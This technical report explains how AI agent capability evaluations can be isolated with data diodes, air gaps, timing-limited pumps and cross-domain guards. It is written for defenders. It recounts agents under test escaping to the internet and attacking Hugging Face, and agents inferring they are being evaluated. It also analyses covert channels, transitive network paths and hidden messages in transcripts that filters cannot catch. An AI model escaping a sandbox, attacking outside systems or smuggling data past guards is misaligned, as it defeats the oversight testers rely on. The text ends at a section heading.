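# One-way networks and air gaps for isolating AI agent evaluations

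## What isolation has to do in an agent evaluation

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps to carry out a task. A capability evaluation tests what an agent can do. AI developers, government institutes and independent testers run these evaluations on new models, often before release. Some of the tests concern dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. An agent in a hacking test runs real commands on real machines, so its testers put a barrier around it. The developers and institutes that have described their set-ups have built this barrier mostly from software.

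Hardware can provide part of this isolation. A data diode is a device whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between an isolated network and others. Governments and operators of critical infrastructure have long used both. Interest in using them for AI tests grew after July 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI exploited a flaw in an internal software service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, Alspach (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that security experts think ordinary network restrictions may no longer contain the strongest models, and that testing them may require an air gap.

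### Why testers switch safeguards off

Commercial models come with protections. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes classifiers, programs that check the inputs and outputs of its Claude models in real time and block prohibited activity such as writing malware. If testers leave the classifiers on and the agent fails at a break-in, they cannot tell whether it lacked the skill or a classifier stopped it, and they learn little about what would happen if someone bypassed the classifiers. OpenAI therefore runs its hacking evaluation, ExploitGym, without the production classifiers to estimate the most that a model can do.

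Government testers do much the same. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and developers frequently give it models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges in its *Incident Report* (2026) that it has also given agents access to the open internet while some safety filters were off. It did so to give the agents the tools a real attacker would have, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

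The missing protections affect what an agent attempts as well as what it succeeds in doing. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt (its standing instructions) and harness (the program that turns a model's text into actions). That is a best case from a single evaluation, but it suggests that removing the ordinary product settings can also remove much of the model's restraint, and the barrier has to make up for that loss.

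Hacking tests make isolation harder because, as Anthropic points out, they favour persistence and ingenuity in getting round obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times. If an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of trying something harmful in each run, the chance that it does so at least once in 10,000 independent runs is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

### One evaluation from start to finish

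Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for running evaluations, illustrates what has to move where. For example, a task might require the agent to break into a simulated server and read a secret string.

Before the run, the model's weights (the billions of numbers set by training) have to be on the computers that will run the model. The task files go into a sandbox, a software-enforced environment that limits what the agent's code can reach. AISI's *Sandboxing* shows that one task can have several sandboxes, so that the agent works in one while a "victim" machine with the secret string runs in another. Each sandbox starts from an image, a stored copy of a system and its programs, and the agent may need more packages during the run. OpenAI provided these through an internal mirror, a server in its research network that supplied copies of public packages, so that sandboxes did not have to contact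 public registries themselves.

The evaluation program then sends the task to the model as a prompt. The model answers with a tool call, such as a command that lists the files on a disk. The program runs the command in the sandbox, collects the output (Inspect's default limit is 10 megabytes per command), adds it to the conversation and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This loop can repeat hundreds of times in a long task.

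At the end, a scorer checks whether the agent found the string, and the program writes a log. Some testers record more than the conversation. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agent security, can also log the processes each tool call starts, the files it changes and the network connections it opens. Researchers generally want to study this material on their own computers, so logs and scores have to leave the isolated system.

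This design separates the model from the place where the agent's actions run. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect itself runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the same separation. Its *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a system in which a trusted "runner" makes every call to the model, while the untrusted sandbox has no key to the model and no address for it. The runner has internet access, but the sandbox has none by default.

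A sandbox without internet access is only one part of an evaluation, and the other parts may well be online. AISI warns its users that switching off a container's network does not restrict the evaluation program or the connection to the model, and that a web-search tool running outside the sandbox keeps working. AISI is also considering how to defend the evaluation program against agents that try to reach its code from inside the sandbox.

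### What the barrier has to stop

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) uses "sandbox" more broadly, to mean a whole instrumented experiment. It defines a sandbox as S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R): the system under test, its environment, the boundary, the inputs that experimenters control, the monitoring, the means of intervening, the evidence the experiment leaves behind, and the residual risk. Its threat model covers two kinds of failure. Something may cross the boundary outwards and do harm, or an attack may corrupt the apparatus so that the evidence no longer supports the conclusion. In agent evaluations, isolation therefore has four aims, which concern different flows of data.

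The most obvious purpose of isolation is to stop the agent from acting on outside systems. This requires blocking data from leaving the enclosure, which is the whole isolated network in which the agent runs, including its sandboxes and the services they share. Most attacks on a remote server need replies from that server, but blocking outbound traffic is enough because a request that never leaves can do no damage. Blocking only inbound traffic would be weaker, since an agent that already had a working command could send it without seeing a reply.

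Keeping secrets in also means controlling outward traffic, but here what leaves matters more than where it goes. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which draws on workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists, lists model theft and accidental exposure among the seven risks of outside testing. Hazardous results need the same protection, because an agent that finds an unknown flaw in widely used software has produced something criminals would want. AISI notes that agents may put sensitive information into their requests to outside services, either because somebody tricked them or through their own reasoning. The size of the secret also matters. The weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, so a very slow leak might take years to carry them out, whereas a password or a short attack program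 fits into a few kilobytes. Testers cannot forbid all outward traffic, because the logs have to leave and may contain the hazardous result.

Information that reaches the agent from outside can make the results of an evaluation unreliable. An agent with web access may find the answer to its task online and score well without the skill being tested. It may also read a prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page or file to redirect a model. Answers can also be present in the evaluation environment, so METR recommends putting hidden tests and reference solutions in a container with no network access. Isolation can't block information already in the model. In one AISI experiment, an agent inferred that it was in a sandboxed evaluation from the nature of its deployment and from information it had about the institute's work. An agent that detects an evaluation may behave differently than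 it would in ordinary use.

Testers also have to keep parallel runs from exchanging data inside the enclosure. If one run can read what another has left behind, their scores are no longer independent measurements. *AgentCanary* starts each task in a temporary container to prevent this, to let others reproduce the conditions, and to keep destructive commands from reaching the host computer. METR blocks direct traffic between the sandboxes of different runs, but a package server that every run can write to would connect them again. A data diode or air gap at the edge of the enclosure cannot keep runs apart, because traffic between them never reaches the edge.

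### From software rules to a missing cable

AISI classifies isolation along three axes: which tools the model may use, how well the host computer withstands an escape, and what the agent can reach over the network. In the table below, containers and virtual machines belong to the host axis and the other barriers to the network axis. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files and devices.

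| Barrier | What it is | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Container | A walled-off group of processes that shares the host computer's kernel | The host's operating system |
| Virtual machine | A software imitation of a whole computer, with a kernel of its own | A hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, with support from the processor |
| Firewall | A filter that passes or drops network traffic, typically by address and type of connection | Rules, usually in software |
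| Guard | A device or program that inspects data crossing between two networks and blocks whatever its rules do not allow | Rules about content |
| Data diode | A device that can carry data in one direction only | Hardware with no return path |
| Air gap | No network connection to other networks | The absence of a link |

Containers share the host's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel can let code escape. Code in a virtual machine has to get past the hypervisor too. Docker's *Isolation layers* names the shared kernel as the difference between a container and the small virtual machines in which Docker now runs coding agents. AISI also tells its users not to rely on a restricted user account inside a container, because a capable model may gain full control there.

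Software barriers can also fail through misconfiguration, even if the software has no flaw and the agent is not clever. Inspect's automatically generated Docker configuration turns the network off. If a tester supplies a custom configuration, it replaces that file completely, and Docker's default gives the container outbound internet access unless the tester adds the line that forbids it.

Even correct firewall rules may permit more than their author intended. Suppose a firewall lets a sandbox connect to a package server, and the package server can connect to the internet. An agent that gains control of the server has a transitive path, a route to a forbidden network through a service it is allowed to use. Filters that inspect requests also have limits. For sandboxes that need certain websites, METR runs a proxy, an intermediary for web traffic, which by default accepts little beyond requests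 to read. Data can still flow out, because every request to read a page is itself a message to the outside and the address in it can contain data, as METR acknowledges in its documentation.

Using an address in this way is a covert channel, a path that carries information without being designed or permitted to. Such channels can exist at every level of the table. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) surveys the ones that remain when there is no network, including sound, light, heat and radio emissions from ordinary computers. Guri's definition of an air gap is looser than the table's because it includes "logical" disconnection, and the difference matters in practice. In one of METR's options, a virtual machine has no network card, but a relay carries permitted connections to a proxy outside, so software still controls which connections get through. A physical gap has no such rules to get wrong, although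 people still carry data across it on USB drives and other removable media.

### Why the location of the model matters

Most outside testers don't have their own copy of the model they are testing. They send prompts to the developer's API, an interface through which one program uses another over a network, and receive the answers. Anthropic now asks its partners to run hacking evaluations, by default, in a sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection allowed is to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. This setup is tightly restricted but is not an air gap, because each turn of the agent's loop sends a prompt out and brings an answer back, possibly hundreds of times in one task. The link has to work in both directions, so putting a data diode in it would stop the evaluation at the first step.

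Moving the internet link from the sandbox to a separate runner, as METR does, takes it out of the agent's direct reach, but the enclosure is still connected to the internet. Only a site that also hosts the model can do without a connection, because the exchange between agent and model then stays inside the enclosure. Packages can come from an offline cache on the site. The remaining transfers, weights and task files going in and logs and scores coming out, can wait.

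Running an open-weight model in isolation is mainly a question of hardware, since anyone can download the weights. Closed models are harder, because a developer that sends its weights to an outside site has to trust that site's security as much as its own. Hurel and colleagues distinguish black-box access, in which an evaluator can only send queries and observe the outputs, from white-box access, which includes the weights, and they find that the security risk grows with the depth of access. A developer can avoid handing over its weights by building the isolated environment around its own machines. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes offline environments of this kind for training and evaluation.

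Handing over closed weights has a precedent. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 Grace Hopper processors, was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. According to a Vox article that van der Weij excerpted, an OpenAI representative had brought the weights to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, with armed security. Los Alamos uses the model for national security research, such as studying how plutonium ages, rather than to test what o3 can do with its safeguards off. According to NIST, CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments, so evaluations may follow.

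Hosting the model on the site means the enclosure also has to protect the model's weights. With a remote API, an agent that breaks out of its sandbox would still have to get past the developer's own defences to reach the weights. Inside an air-gapped site, the weights and the agent are on the same isolated network, so testers need a strong internal boundary between them.

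## Data diodes: how hardware makes a link one-way

At a site that hosts its own model, a data diode can carry the weights and task files in, or the logs and scores out, over a network link without opening a route back. Software faults on either side can't reverse the flow, because the link's physical parts set its direction.

### How light enforces the direction

Two fibre-optic network devices usually communicate over a pair of glass fibres. Each device has a transmit port with a light source and a receive port with a light sensor. One fibre carries light from the first device's transmitter to the second device's sensor, and the other carries light back. To make a data diode, an engineer connects only one of the fibres.

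The sending device then turns its electrical signal into pulses of light, which travel along the fibre to the receiving computer's sensor, and the sensor turns them back into an electrical signal. The receiving computer cannot reply because no fibre joins its transmitter to the sender and its sensor cannot emit light. *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode* (Stevens, 1999), a report for Australia's defence research organisation, describes the lack of a return fibre as the device's essential feature.

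Many network devices do not transmit unless they detect incoming light, so removing the return fibre can stop the sender from working. Stevens solved this with a third transceiver, which shines a steady signal at the sender and has no connection to the receiving network. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) instead uses a splitter, which sends part of the sender's light back to the sender's receive port and the rest to the receiver. Story and den Besten covered the receiver's unused transmit port with electrical tape. Their parts cost about $70, while some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000.

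An inspector can check this arrangement much more easily than a firewall. According to Stevens, secrecy on the receiving side depends on two facts: no fibre connects that side's transmitter to the sender, and nobody has replaced the receiving sensor with a part that can also transmit. If both are true, even malicious software on both computers cannot send data back through the diode. Stevens excludes fibre equipment that transmits and receives through the same port, because a single fibre would then carry traffic both ways.

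### What stops working without replies

Most internet traffic uses the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which depends on replies. Two computers exchange three short messages to open a connection. The receiver then acknowledges data as it arrives, and the sender resends anything unacknowledged. A diode blocks the replies, so TCP cannot work through it. A web browser has the further problem that it must send a request before it can receive a page. Even the routine exchange that a computer uses to find its neighbour's hardware address fails, so Story and den Besten entered the address by hand.

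Diode systems support protocols that need replies by placing a proxy on each side of the link. As *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) explains for industrial control systems, each proxy stands in for the endpoint on the other side. The sending-side proxy accepts the connection and acknowledges the data as if it were the destination. It then repackages the data for the one-way link, usually with the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which sends packets without waiting for replies. The receiving-side proxy unpacks the data and opens an ordinary connection to the real destination. The acknowledgement that the source gets therefore confirms only that its own proxy has the data, not that the data has crossed the link.

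This works for anything one side can send without being asked. Fox-IT's *Fox DataDiode Data Sheet* (2022) lists file transfer, email, system logs and time signals among the protocols its product supports. Live browsing is impossible, but Stevens proposed a substitute: a program on the sending side copies chosen web pages through the diode and sends them again when they change. An evaluation site could fill an offline cache in the same way.

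Packets can still go missing, and the sender never finds out. To help the receiver notice, the sender includes a checksum, a short value calculated from the data. If the receiver calculates a different value, something is missing or damaged. Serial numbers show which item is missing. In Stevens's prototype, a small packet announced each file's length and serial number, and a program on the receiving side looked for gaps and listed what the sender should repeat. Stevens specified that this list must not travel back electronically, because that could create a covert channel, so a person has to pass it on.

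Repeated sending and error-correcting codes can repair losses automatically. A simple code takes two packets, A and B, and adds a third that records, bit by bit, whether they differ. If any one of the three is lost, the receiver can rebuild it from the other two. Larger codes work on the same principle. UDPcast, a free transfer program, can add 32 repair packets to every 128 data packets, and the receiver can recover the data if at most 32 of the 160 are lost. This adds 25% to the traffic, whereas sending everything twice adds 100%. Commercial products combine several methods. Arbit (2021), for example, says its diode uses checksums, detection of lost packets and an error-correcting code.

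### Sending a terabyte

Suppose a site wants to bring in one terabyte (10^12 bytes) of model weights. At 1,400 bytes per packet, the transfer takes about 714 million packets. Sending them once at 10 gigabits per second takes 8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^10 = 800 seconds, ignoring the small overhead of packet headers.

If the link loses one packet in a million, about 714 go missing, so a single transmission will almost certainly be incomplete. Sending everything twice takes 1,600 seconds, or just under 27 minutes. If the losses are independent, each packet has a one in 10^12 chance of being lost both times. The expected number of missing packets then falls to about 0.0007, which means roughly one such transfer in 1,400 would still have a gap.

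Real packet losses are not independent. Story and den Besten sent terabytes of test data through their diode and found that 99.99% of the packet loss on Linux happened because the receiving program emptied its memory buffer too slowly and the buffer overflowed. These losses came in clusters. If a sender transmits each packet twice in immediate succession, one overflow can lose both copies, so the second copy adds much less protection than calculated.

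Their own program, pydiode, therefore sends a block of 100 packets and then repeats the whole block, so the two copies of each packet are 100 packets apart. It also sends a checksum of the entire transfer. On Linux, 99.62% of transfers succeeded when pydiode sent the data once at full speed, and all 10,000 succeeded when it sent everything twice. Each transfer carried one gigabit, so the 10,000 transfers total 1.25 terabytes. That is slightly more than the single shipment of weights in the example, and too little to show that a terabyte would almost always arrive intact. A long enough burst of losses could also destroy both copies of a packet, since one test with a simpler program lost 109 packets close together.

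A faster receiver may help more than stronger error correction. Story and den Besten's simple program succeeded in 99.61% of full-speed transfers when a single thread read packets and wrote them out, one task at a time. When they limited the sender to 500 megabits per second, success fell to 32.62%. With a separate thread for writing, every transfer at the lower speed succeeded. The error-correcting program lidi failed in 0.71% of transfers with its default 2% of repair data and in none with 50%. On this gigabit equipment, lidi's fastest reliable setting took 1.61 seconds per gigabit. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 3.6 hours.

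### Pointing a diode inwards or outwards

A diode can carry data either into the enclosure (inward-only) or out of it (outward-only). Two sets of access rules developed for the US military in the 1970s explain why the direction matters.

To protect secrecy, the Bell-LaPadula rules give each program and each piece of data a secrecy level. A program may read data only at or below its own level and write data only at or above that level. Suppose a program s reads from file a and writes to file b. The reading rule requires level(a) ≤ level(s), and the writing rule requires level(s) ≤ level(b), so level(a) ≤ level(b). Information therefore can't reach a lower secrecy level, however many programs pass it along, even if those programs are untrusted.

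The Biba rules, set out in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), protect integrity, which means they guard data against improper modification. They reverse both inequalities, so a program may read only data of equal or higher integrity and write only to data of equal or lower integrity. Information can then never move from a less trusted source to a more trusted destination. According to the 1977 report, the protection is only as good as the levels that people assign.

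Story and den Besten apply both models to diodes. If no information can leave a secret system, even an attacker who controls the system cannot get its secrets out. If nothing can enter a system from less trusted systems, those systems cannot corrupt it. The following table applies this to an agent evaluation.

| | Inward-only diode | Outward-only diode |
|---|---|---|
| Typical traffic | Weights, task files, software packages | Logs, scores, alerts |
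| Protects inside the enclosure | Secrets, such as weights and hazardous results | Integrity, because outsiders cannot send commands or planted text |
| Protects outside the enclosure | Systems that the agent might attack | Secrets that the agent might try to read |
| Remaining danger | Harmful or misleading content coming in | Secrets or harmful files going out |

An inward-only diode is the more natural choice for a dangerous hacking test, because the most urgent aims are to stop the agent from acting on outside systems and to keep its results secret. With an outward-only diode, an agent that controlled the sending computer could still try to exploit a flaw in the proxy on the far side. Stevens recommends outward-only diodes where both networks handle data at the same classification level and the sending network has stricter controls, as when a bank passes selected records to a more accessible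 system.

Testers would often like to protect both secrecy and integrity, but the rules may then leave them with no link at all. In a university lecture, Ray (2018) shows that if one label sets both the secrecy and the integrity of data, the two models conflict and no information may flow between levels. Separate labels for secrecy and integrity avoid this. A high-secrecy enclosure could then accept task files if someone outside has checked them well enough to give them high integrity. Getting results out is harder because it breaks the Bell-LaPadula restriction on writing. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) exempts "trustworthy" programs from that restriction if someone first demonstrates that they will not leak secrets.

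### Why two diodes can make a two-way link

A site that needs traffic in both directions might install one inward diode and one outward diode. Together they could give the agent a two-way connection, even if each works as designed.

Suppose the agent sends a web request through the outward diode. A program outside receives the request, fetches the page and sends it back through the inward diode. The agent now has slow web access because the program connects the two paths, even though each diode still carries data in only one direction. The same arrangement could carry prompts to a remote model and bring back its answers.

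The safety of the pair therefore depends on what connects the two diodes. If a general-purpose computer forwards everything, the diodes add little protection against an agent that tries to communicate. A program that accepts only numerical scores within a fixed range protects much better, but it has to make decisions about content, which is the job of a guard. A person can also be the connection, for instance when a researcher reads the agent's log and then loads a file the agent requested in it. Information still travels in both directions this way, though slowly.

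Testers can weaken the loop by using the diodes at different times. They could load the weights and tasks, disconnect the inward diode, run the evaluation, and connect the outward diode only after the run ends. The agent could still influence what comes in for a later run, but it could not exchange messages with the outside during the current one.

### The Pump: allowing a few replies

Some users need more reliability than a pure diode provides. In the 1990s, the US Naval Research Laboratory developed the Pump, a device that passes messages from a less secret system (Low) to a more secret one (High) and sends Low a controlled stream of acknowledgements. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) explains that without acknowledgements, Low cannot determine whether High has crashed or a message has gone missing, but that High can leak secrets through ordinary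 acknowledgements.

The leak comes from the timing of the acknowledgements, whatever they contain. A Trojan horse (a hidden hostile program) on High can signal to a partner on Low by answering quickly for a zero and slowly for a one. Sandhu notes in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* that access rules such as Bell-LaPadula can't control covert channels of this sort. In an AI evaluation, an agent that had taken over the receiving computer would be in the position of the Trojan horse on High.

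Kang and Moskowitz calculated how fast data could leak. If a quick acknowledgement takes time d and a slow one takes 2d, the number of different messages that fit into a time k is N(k) = N(k − d) + N(k − 2d). This is the Fibonacci rule, which gives a capacity of log2(1.618) ÷ d, or about 0.69 ÷ d bits per unit of time. Using more than two delays raises the limit towards 1 ÷ d. Since d cannot be shorter than T, the system's fixed overhead for an acknowledgement, they took 1 ÷ T as the worst case.

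The Pump reduces this by putting a buffer with room for n messages between the two systems. Low normally gets its acknowledgement when the message enters the buffer, so it does not have to wait for High. If High slows down, the buffer could fill up, and each of High's delays would then directly delay Low's acknowledgements. To prevent this, the Pump keeps a moving average of High's recent response times and delays its acknowledgements to Low by random amounts, so that on average they match High's pace. These random delays have no upper limit because, with a fixed maximum, High could wait longer than the maximum and send a signal that the randomness could not hide.

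According to this analysis, the worst-case leak falls from 1 ÷ T to 1 ÷ (nT), where n is the number of messages the buffer holds. For example, if T is one millisecond and the buffer holds 100 messages, the limit drops from 1,000 bits per second to 10. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take about 25,000 years to leak, but a 32-byte password would take about 26 seconds.

The argument for this limit is not a complete proof. High might try to signal by gradually changing the average delay. Kang and Moskowitz called a full analysis of this strategy quite complicated and gave qualitative reasons for thinking that the limit still held.

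*A network pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Lee, 1996) extended the design to networks, where it also has to share capacity fairly and withstand attempts to block service. The Pump has to be trustworthy in a way that a diode does not, because a faulty or compromised Pump could pass High's messages back to Low. Stevens, who describes a diode as a Pump whose return channel has zero capacity, expected the Pump to be significantly harder to evaluate. *The Pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, 2005), a retrospective by the device's developers, lists manufacturing and certification difficulties among its subjects.

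### What a diode leaves unprotected

A working diode guarantees that data crosses a link in only one direction, but it doesn't make the data harmless. Stevens warns that a virus or an infected document can enter through an inward diode and destroy or alter files on the receiving network, even though it can't send any of them back. The same is true of a prompt injection hidden in a web page copied into an evaluation. Sites therefore add content checks, which the US government requires for many transfers between its classified networks.

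The guarantee also depends on correct installation. A technician might connect the diode the wrong way round, use equipment that sends data both ways through one port, or leave an ordinary cable connected alongside the diode. Stevens recommends physically protecting the equipment, because someone with access could reconfigure or bypass it.

Management connections that bypass a diode are easy to overlook. Story and den Besten joined their two test computers with a direct Ethernet cable, so that the sender could control the receiver and automate the measurements, and connected both to the campus network. This made sense for measuring packet loss, and they checked that the test data went through the diode. At a site that relied on the diode for isolation, either connection would give an attacker a way around it. So would remote maintenance, monitoring or backup systems that connect to both sides.

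The proxies also need care, because they are ordinary software that handles data from a network the site may not trust. They cannot reverse the flow through the diode, but an attacker who takes over the receiving proxy may be able to corrupt the data it delivers or attack other computers on the receiving side. Proxies vary widely in size. Story and den Besten counted 1,887 lines of code in pydiode, while lidi has 3,592 lines and depends on another 887,355 written by others.

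Story and den Besten also found reliability faults in free transfer programs. Netcat, a general networking tool with no protection against loss, completed only 93.89% of transfers. When a lidi transfer failed, the receiving program waited indefinitely. One UDPcast receiver was still waiting after several hours, probably because it had missed the opening packet. These faults do not threaten secrecy, but operators who lose files may be tempted to add a return connection. Story and den Besten could not say how commercial diodes compare, because vendors do not publish reliability data.

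Vendors publish their certifications, many of which refer to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. Its assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that evaluators examined the product more rigorously, not that it stops more kinds of attack. A plus sign after the level means that they also checked extra requirements.

| Product | Published certification or approval | Published top speed |
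|---|---|---|
| Fox DataDiode | EAL7+; NATO COSMIC TOP SECRET | 10 gigabits per second |
| SINA OneWay H | SECRET and NATO SECRET | 1 gigabit per second |
| XTS Diode | Compliance with the US "Raise the Bar" requirements | 10 gigabits per second |
| MetaDefender Optical Diode | EAL4+ | Not given |

The Fox entries come from NCC Group and the Fox-IT data sheet, and the others from the product pages *SINA OneWay H*, BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions* and OPSWAT's *netwall optical diode*. Buyers have to check which parts each certificate covers, because a Common Criteria evaluation applies to specific components in a specific configuration. A certificate for the optical hardware may therefore not cover the proxies.

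The parts also differ in how much maintenance they need. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* notes that diodes seldom need patches, whereas firewall firmware needs regular updates. That is plausible for a fibre and a light sensor, but the proxies and their operating systems still need updates. Adam (2024), in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a US Defense Department presentation, tells agencies that they have to patch and monitor a cross-domain system for as long as it is in use. An isolated site has to bring in those updates as well as its other data.

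## Cross-domain guards: deciding what may cross

A data diode fixes the direction of a transfer but passes on whatever the sending computer transmits, so a site also needs a guard to control the content. Governments usually install guards as part of a cross-domain solution, an approved system that moves data between networks of different trust and may also contain diodes. According to Adam, a cross-domain solution joins networks at different security levels, whereas a firewall generally joins networks at the same level. A cross-domain solution also allows only a few services, such as email and file transfer, and never forwards network packets directly.

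The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) advises designers to block everything by default and pass only data that predefined rules identify as good. Antivirus software typically blocks only what matches signs of known attacks, so it can miss new ones, such as attack code that an agent writes itself.

### One file on its way out

Suppose a program inside the enclosure writes a report on a day's runs, and researchers want it on their office network. The report is a word-processor document with a table of scores, a chart and an attached spreadsheet.

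The program's network connection ends at the guard, which keeps the document and discards the packets that carried it. If the document passes inspection, a component on the far side opens a new connection, as with a diode's proxies. Malformed packets from the enclosure therefore never reach the office computers. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) includes this arrangement in its account of UK practice.

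The guard next has to establish what it has received. A file's name proves little, because anyone can change it. Opening the file with a suitable program gives better evidence, but Everfox points out that a genuine PDF can still contain scripts that run when someone opens it, so the guard also inspects the file's contents. A modern word-processor document is a compressed package with separate parts for text, images and settings. The guard unpacks it and sends each part to a filter for that type of data. It does the same with the attached spreadsheet, which is also a package.

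Reading complicated formats is dangerous because the programs that do it are large and likely to have flaws. The import pattern of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems* summarises, therefore converts complex files into simple ones before checking them. In the example, one program turns the chart into a plain grid of coloured dots and the table into simple structured text. A second, much smaller program then checks the syntax, such as whether each row has the right number of fields, and the meaning, such as whether every score lies between 0 and 100. If a malicious spreadsheet takes over the converter, the attacker still has to get past the checker, which accepts only simple data. The checks are simple enough to build into a circuit, which leaves less software to attack.

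On the office side, another program builds a new document from the checked data. The new document looks like the original but lacks macros (small programs inside a document), editing history and anything else the rules did not cover.

The guard then releases the document or holds it for a person to review. Software is better at finding malformed data than at judging whether a secret should leave. The consultancy Logiq explains that imports and exports carry different risks, and that a technically clean file can still be unfit for release. The guard should also hold the document if a filter crashes. The Australian Signals Directorate wants these systems to fail securely, so that the loss of one component doesn't expose the protected network.

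A guard at the exit of an agent evaluation should stop working attack programs, but such a program may be the main result of a hacking test. Some file formats for incoming model weights can contain code that runs when a computer loads them, so a guard might accept only formats that hold plain arrays of numbers. It could check that the arrays have the expected sizes, but not how the model will behave.

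### Raise the Bar

The US National Security Agency (NSA) sets security requirements for guards through its Raise the Bar programme. The programme was first published in 2018, according to the vendor Green Hills Software. The NSA office that runs the programme, the National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office, formally opened in February 2019. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the programme covers all cross-domain solutions that protect classified US government information, and those that vendors sell for export. A White House memorandum of January 2022 made agencies report their progress towards meeting the requirements.

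The office updates the requirements every year and keeps the detailed text on restricted government sites. Vendors use the acronym RAIN for a central principle, that filters should be redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions* lists RAIN among its design rules.

Redundancy means more than one filter checks each type of data, so a single faulty filter doesn't let a bad file through. "Always invoked" means every file goes through every relevant filter, even if it comes from a trusted sender. A filter is non-bypassable if the design leaves no path from input to output that avoids it.

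Independence prevents filters from sharing the same flaws. *AC-4(27) Redundant/Independent Filtering Mechanisms*, a control from NIST's security catalogue reproduced on myctrl.tools, defines independent filters as ones that use different code and supporting libraries and run as separate processes. Two filters for JPEG images, for instance, should use JPEG libraries from different vendors. If each filter misses 1% of malicious files and their failures are unrelated, both will miss one malicious file in 10,000. If all the misses come from a flaw in a library that both filters use, the pair still misses 1%. A capable attacker would look for such a flaw and then use it every time, so average rates overstate the protection.

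Laboratories certified by the office test whether products meet the requirements. A full assessment covers every feature, including those the customer does not plan to use, and later changes need separate tests. Agencies can deploy only cross-domain solutions on the office's approved list. Adam warns that developing a new one takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars, and recommends buying an existing product and giving it new rules where possible.

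The programme does not cover private companies that test AI models on their own unclassified networks. They could still save time and money by producing results in formats that existing guards handle. Classified evaluations, such as those CAISI's agreements allow, would presumably have to use approved products.

### The UK's new guidance

The NCSC changed its approach to cross-domain security in 2026. Its older guidance had 13 principles, each describing a protection against a given type of attack, according to UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*. The new guidance has six design principles and covers the whole route that data takes. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes the new approach as a pipeline, a sequence of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones of different trust. NCSC's *Cross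 domain approach and architecture* (2026) rejects the idea that a single appliance between two networks can eliminate risk.

The NCSC's threat model fits hacking evaluations well. The NCSC assumes that attackers can find or obtain attacks on unknown flaws and combine several to reach a goal. An agent in a hacking test may be able to do the same from inside the network.

The UK's NCSC is withdrawing its original patterns for importing and exporting data and will replace them over time, Digital Watch reports. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) adds that the NCSC no longer recommends the 13 principles for new end-to-end designs and has promised template patterns and practical advice. The principles remain part of its product assurance work for now. The withdrawal doesn't change the reasons for converting complex files before checking them.

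US rules focus on whether a product meets detailed requirements and has passed its tests, while the UK guidance starts with an organisation's data flows and the threats to them. Evaluation sites need to start with data flows too, because an approved guard's rules may have been written for a different job. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a risk assessment for one use doesn't automatically apply to another. A guard that safely passes fixed-format military messages may therefore be a poor choice for agent transcripts.

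### Why no filter can clear free text

Transcripts are mostly free text, and no filter can certify that free text carries no hidden message. Whether a sentence has a second meaning depends on what its writer and reader have agreed, or on what two copies of the same model would both infer, and the file does not contain that information. The same relevant, accurate account of a run could be innocent from one agent and a signal from another, and a guard could not distinguish the two even by examining every character.

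An agent can convey more information through a guard when it has more acceptable outputs to choose from. If the guard would accept N different outputs from a run, the agent's choice among them can convey at most log2(N) bits to a reader who knows the code. The guard can lower this limit by accepting fewer outputs or by rewriting different outputs to be identical. With free text, N is extremely large because the agent can describe the same events in many acceptable ways.

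The Australian Signals Directorate similarly concludes that data can be hidden among valid complex data of any kind in effectively unlimited ways, so a cross-domain solution can reduce the capacity of covert channels but is unlikely to remove the risk entirely. It also warns that lists of forbidden words alone will not stop a deliberate leak. Adding more filters of the same kind doesn't solve this, because text that obeys the rules would pass them all.

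Human reviewers can't detect a private code either, and they would struggle with the volume. One gigabyte of English text contains roughly 170 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 11,000 hours, or more than five working years, to read it.

### When the log is the attack

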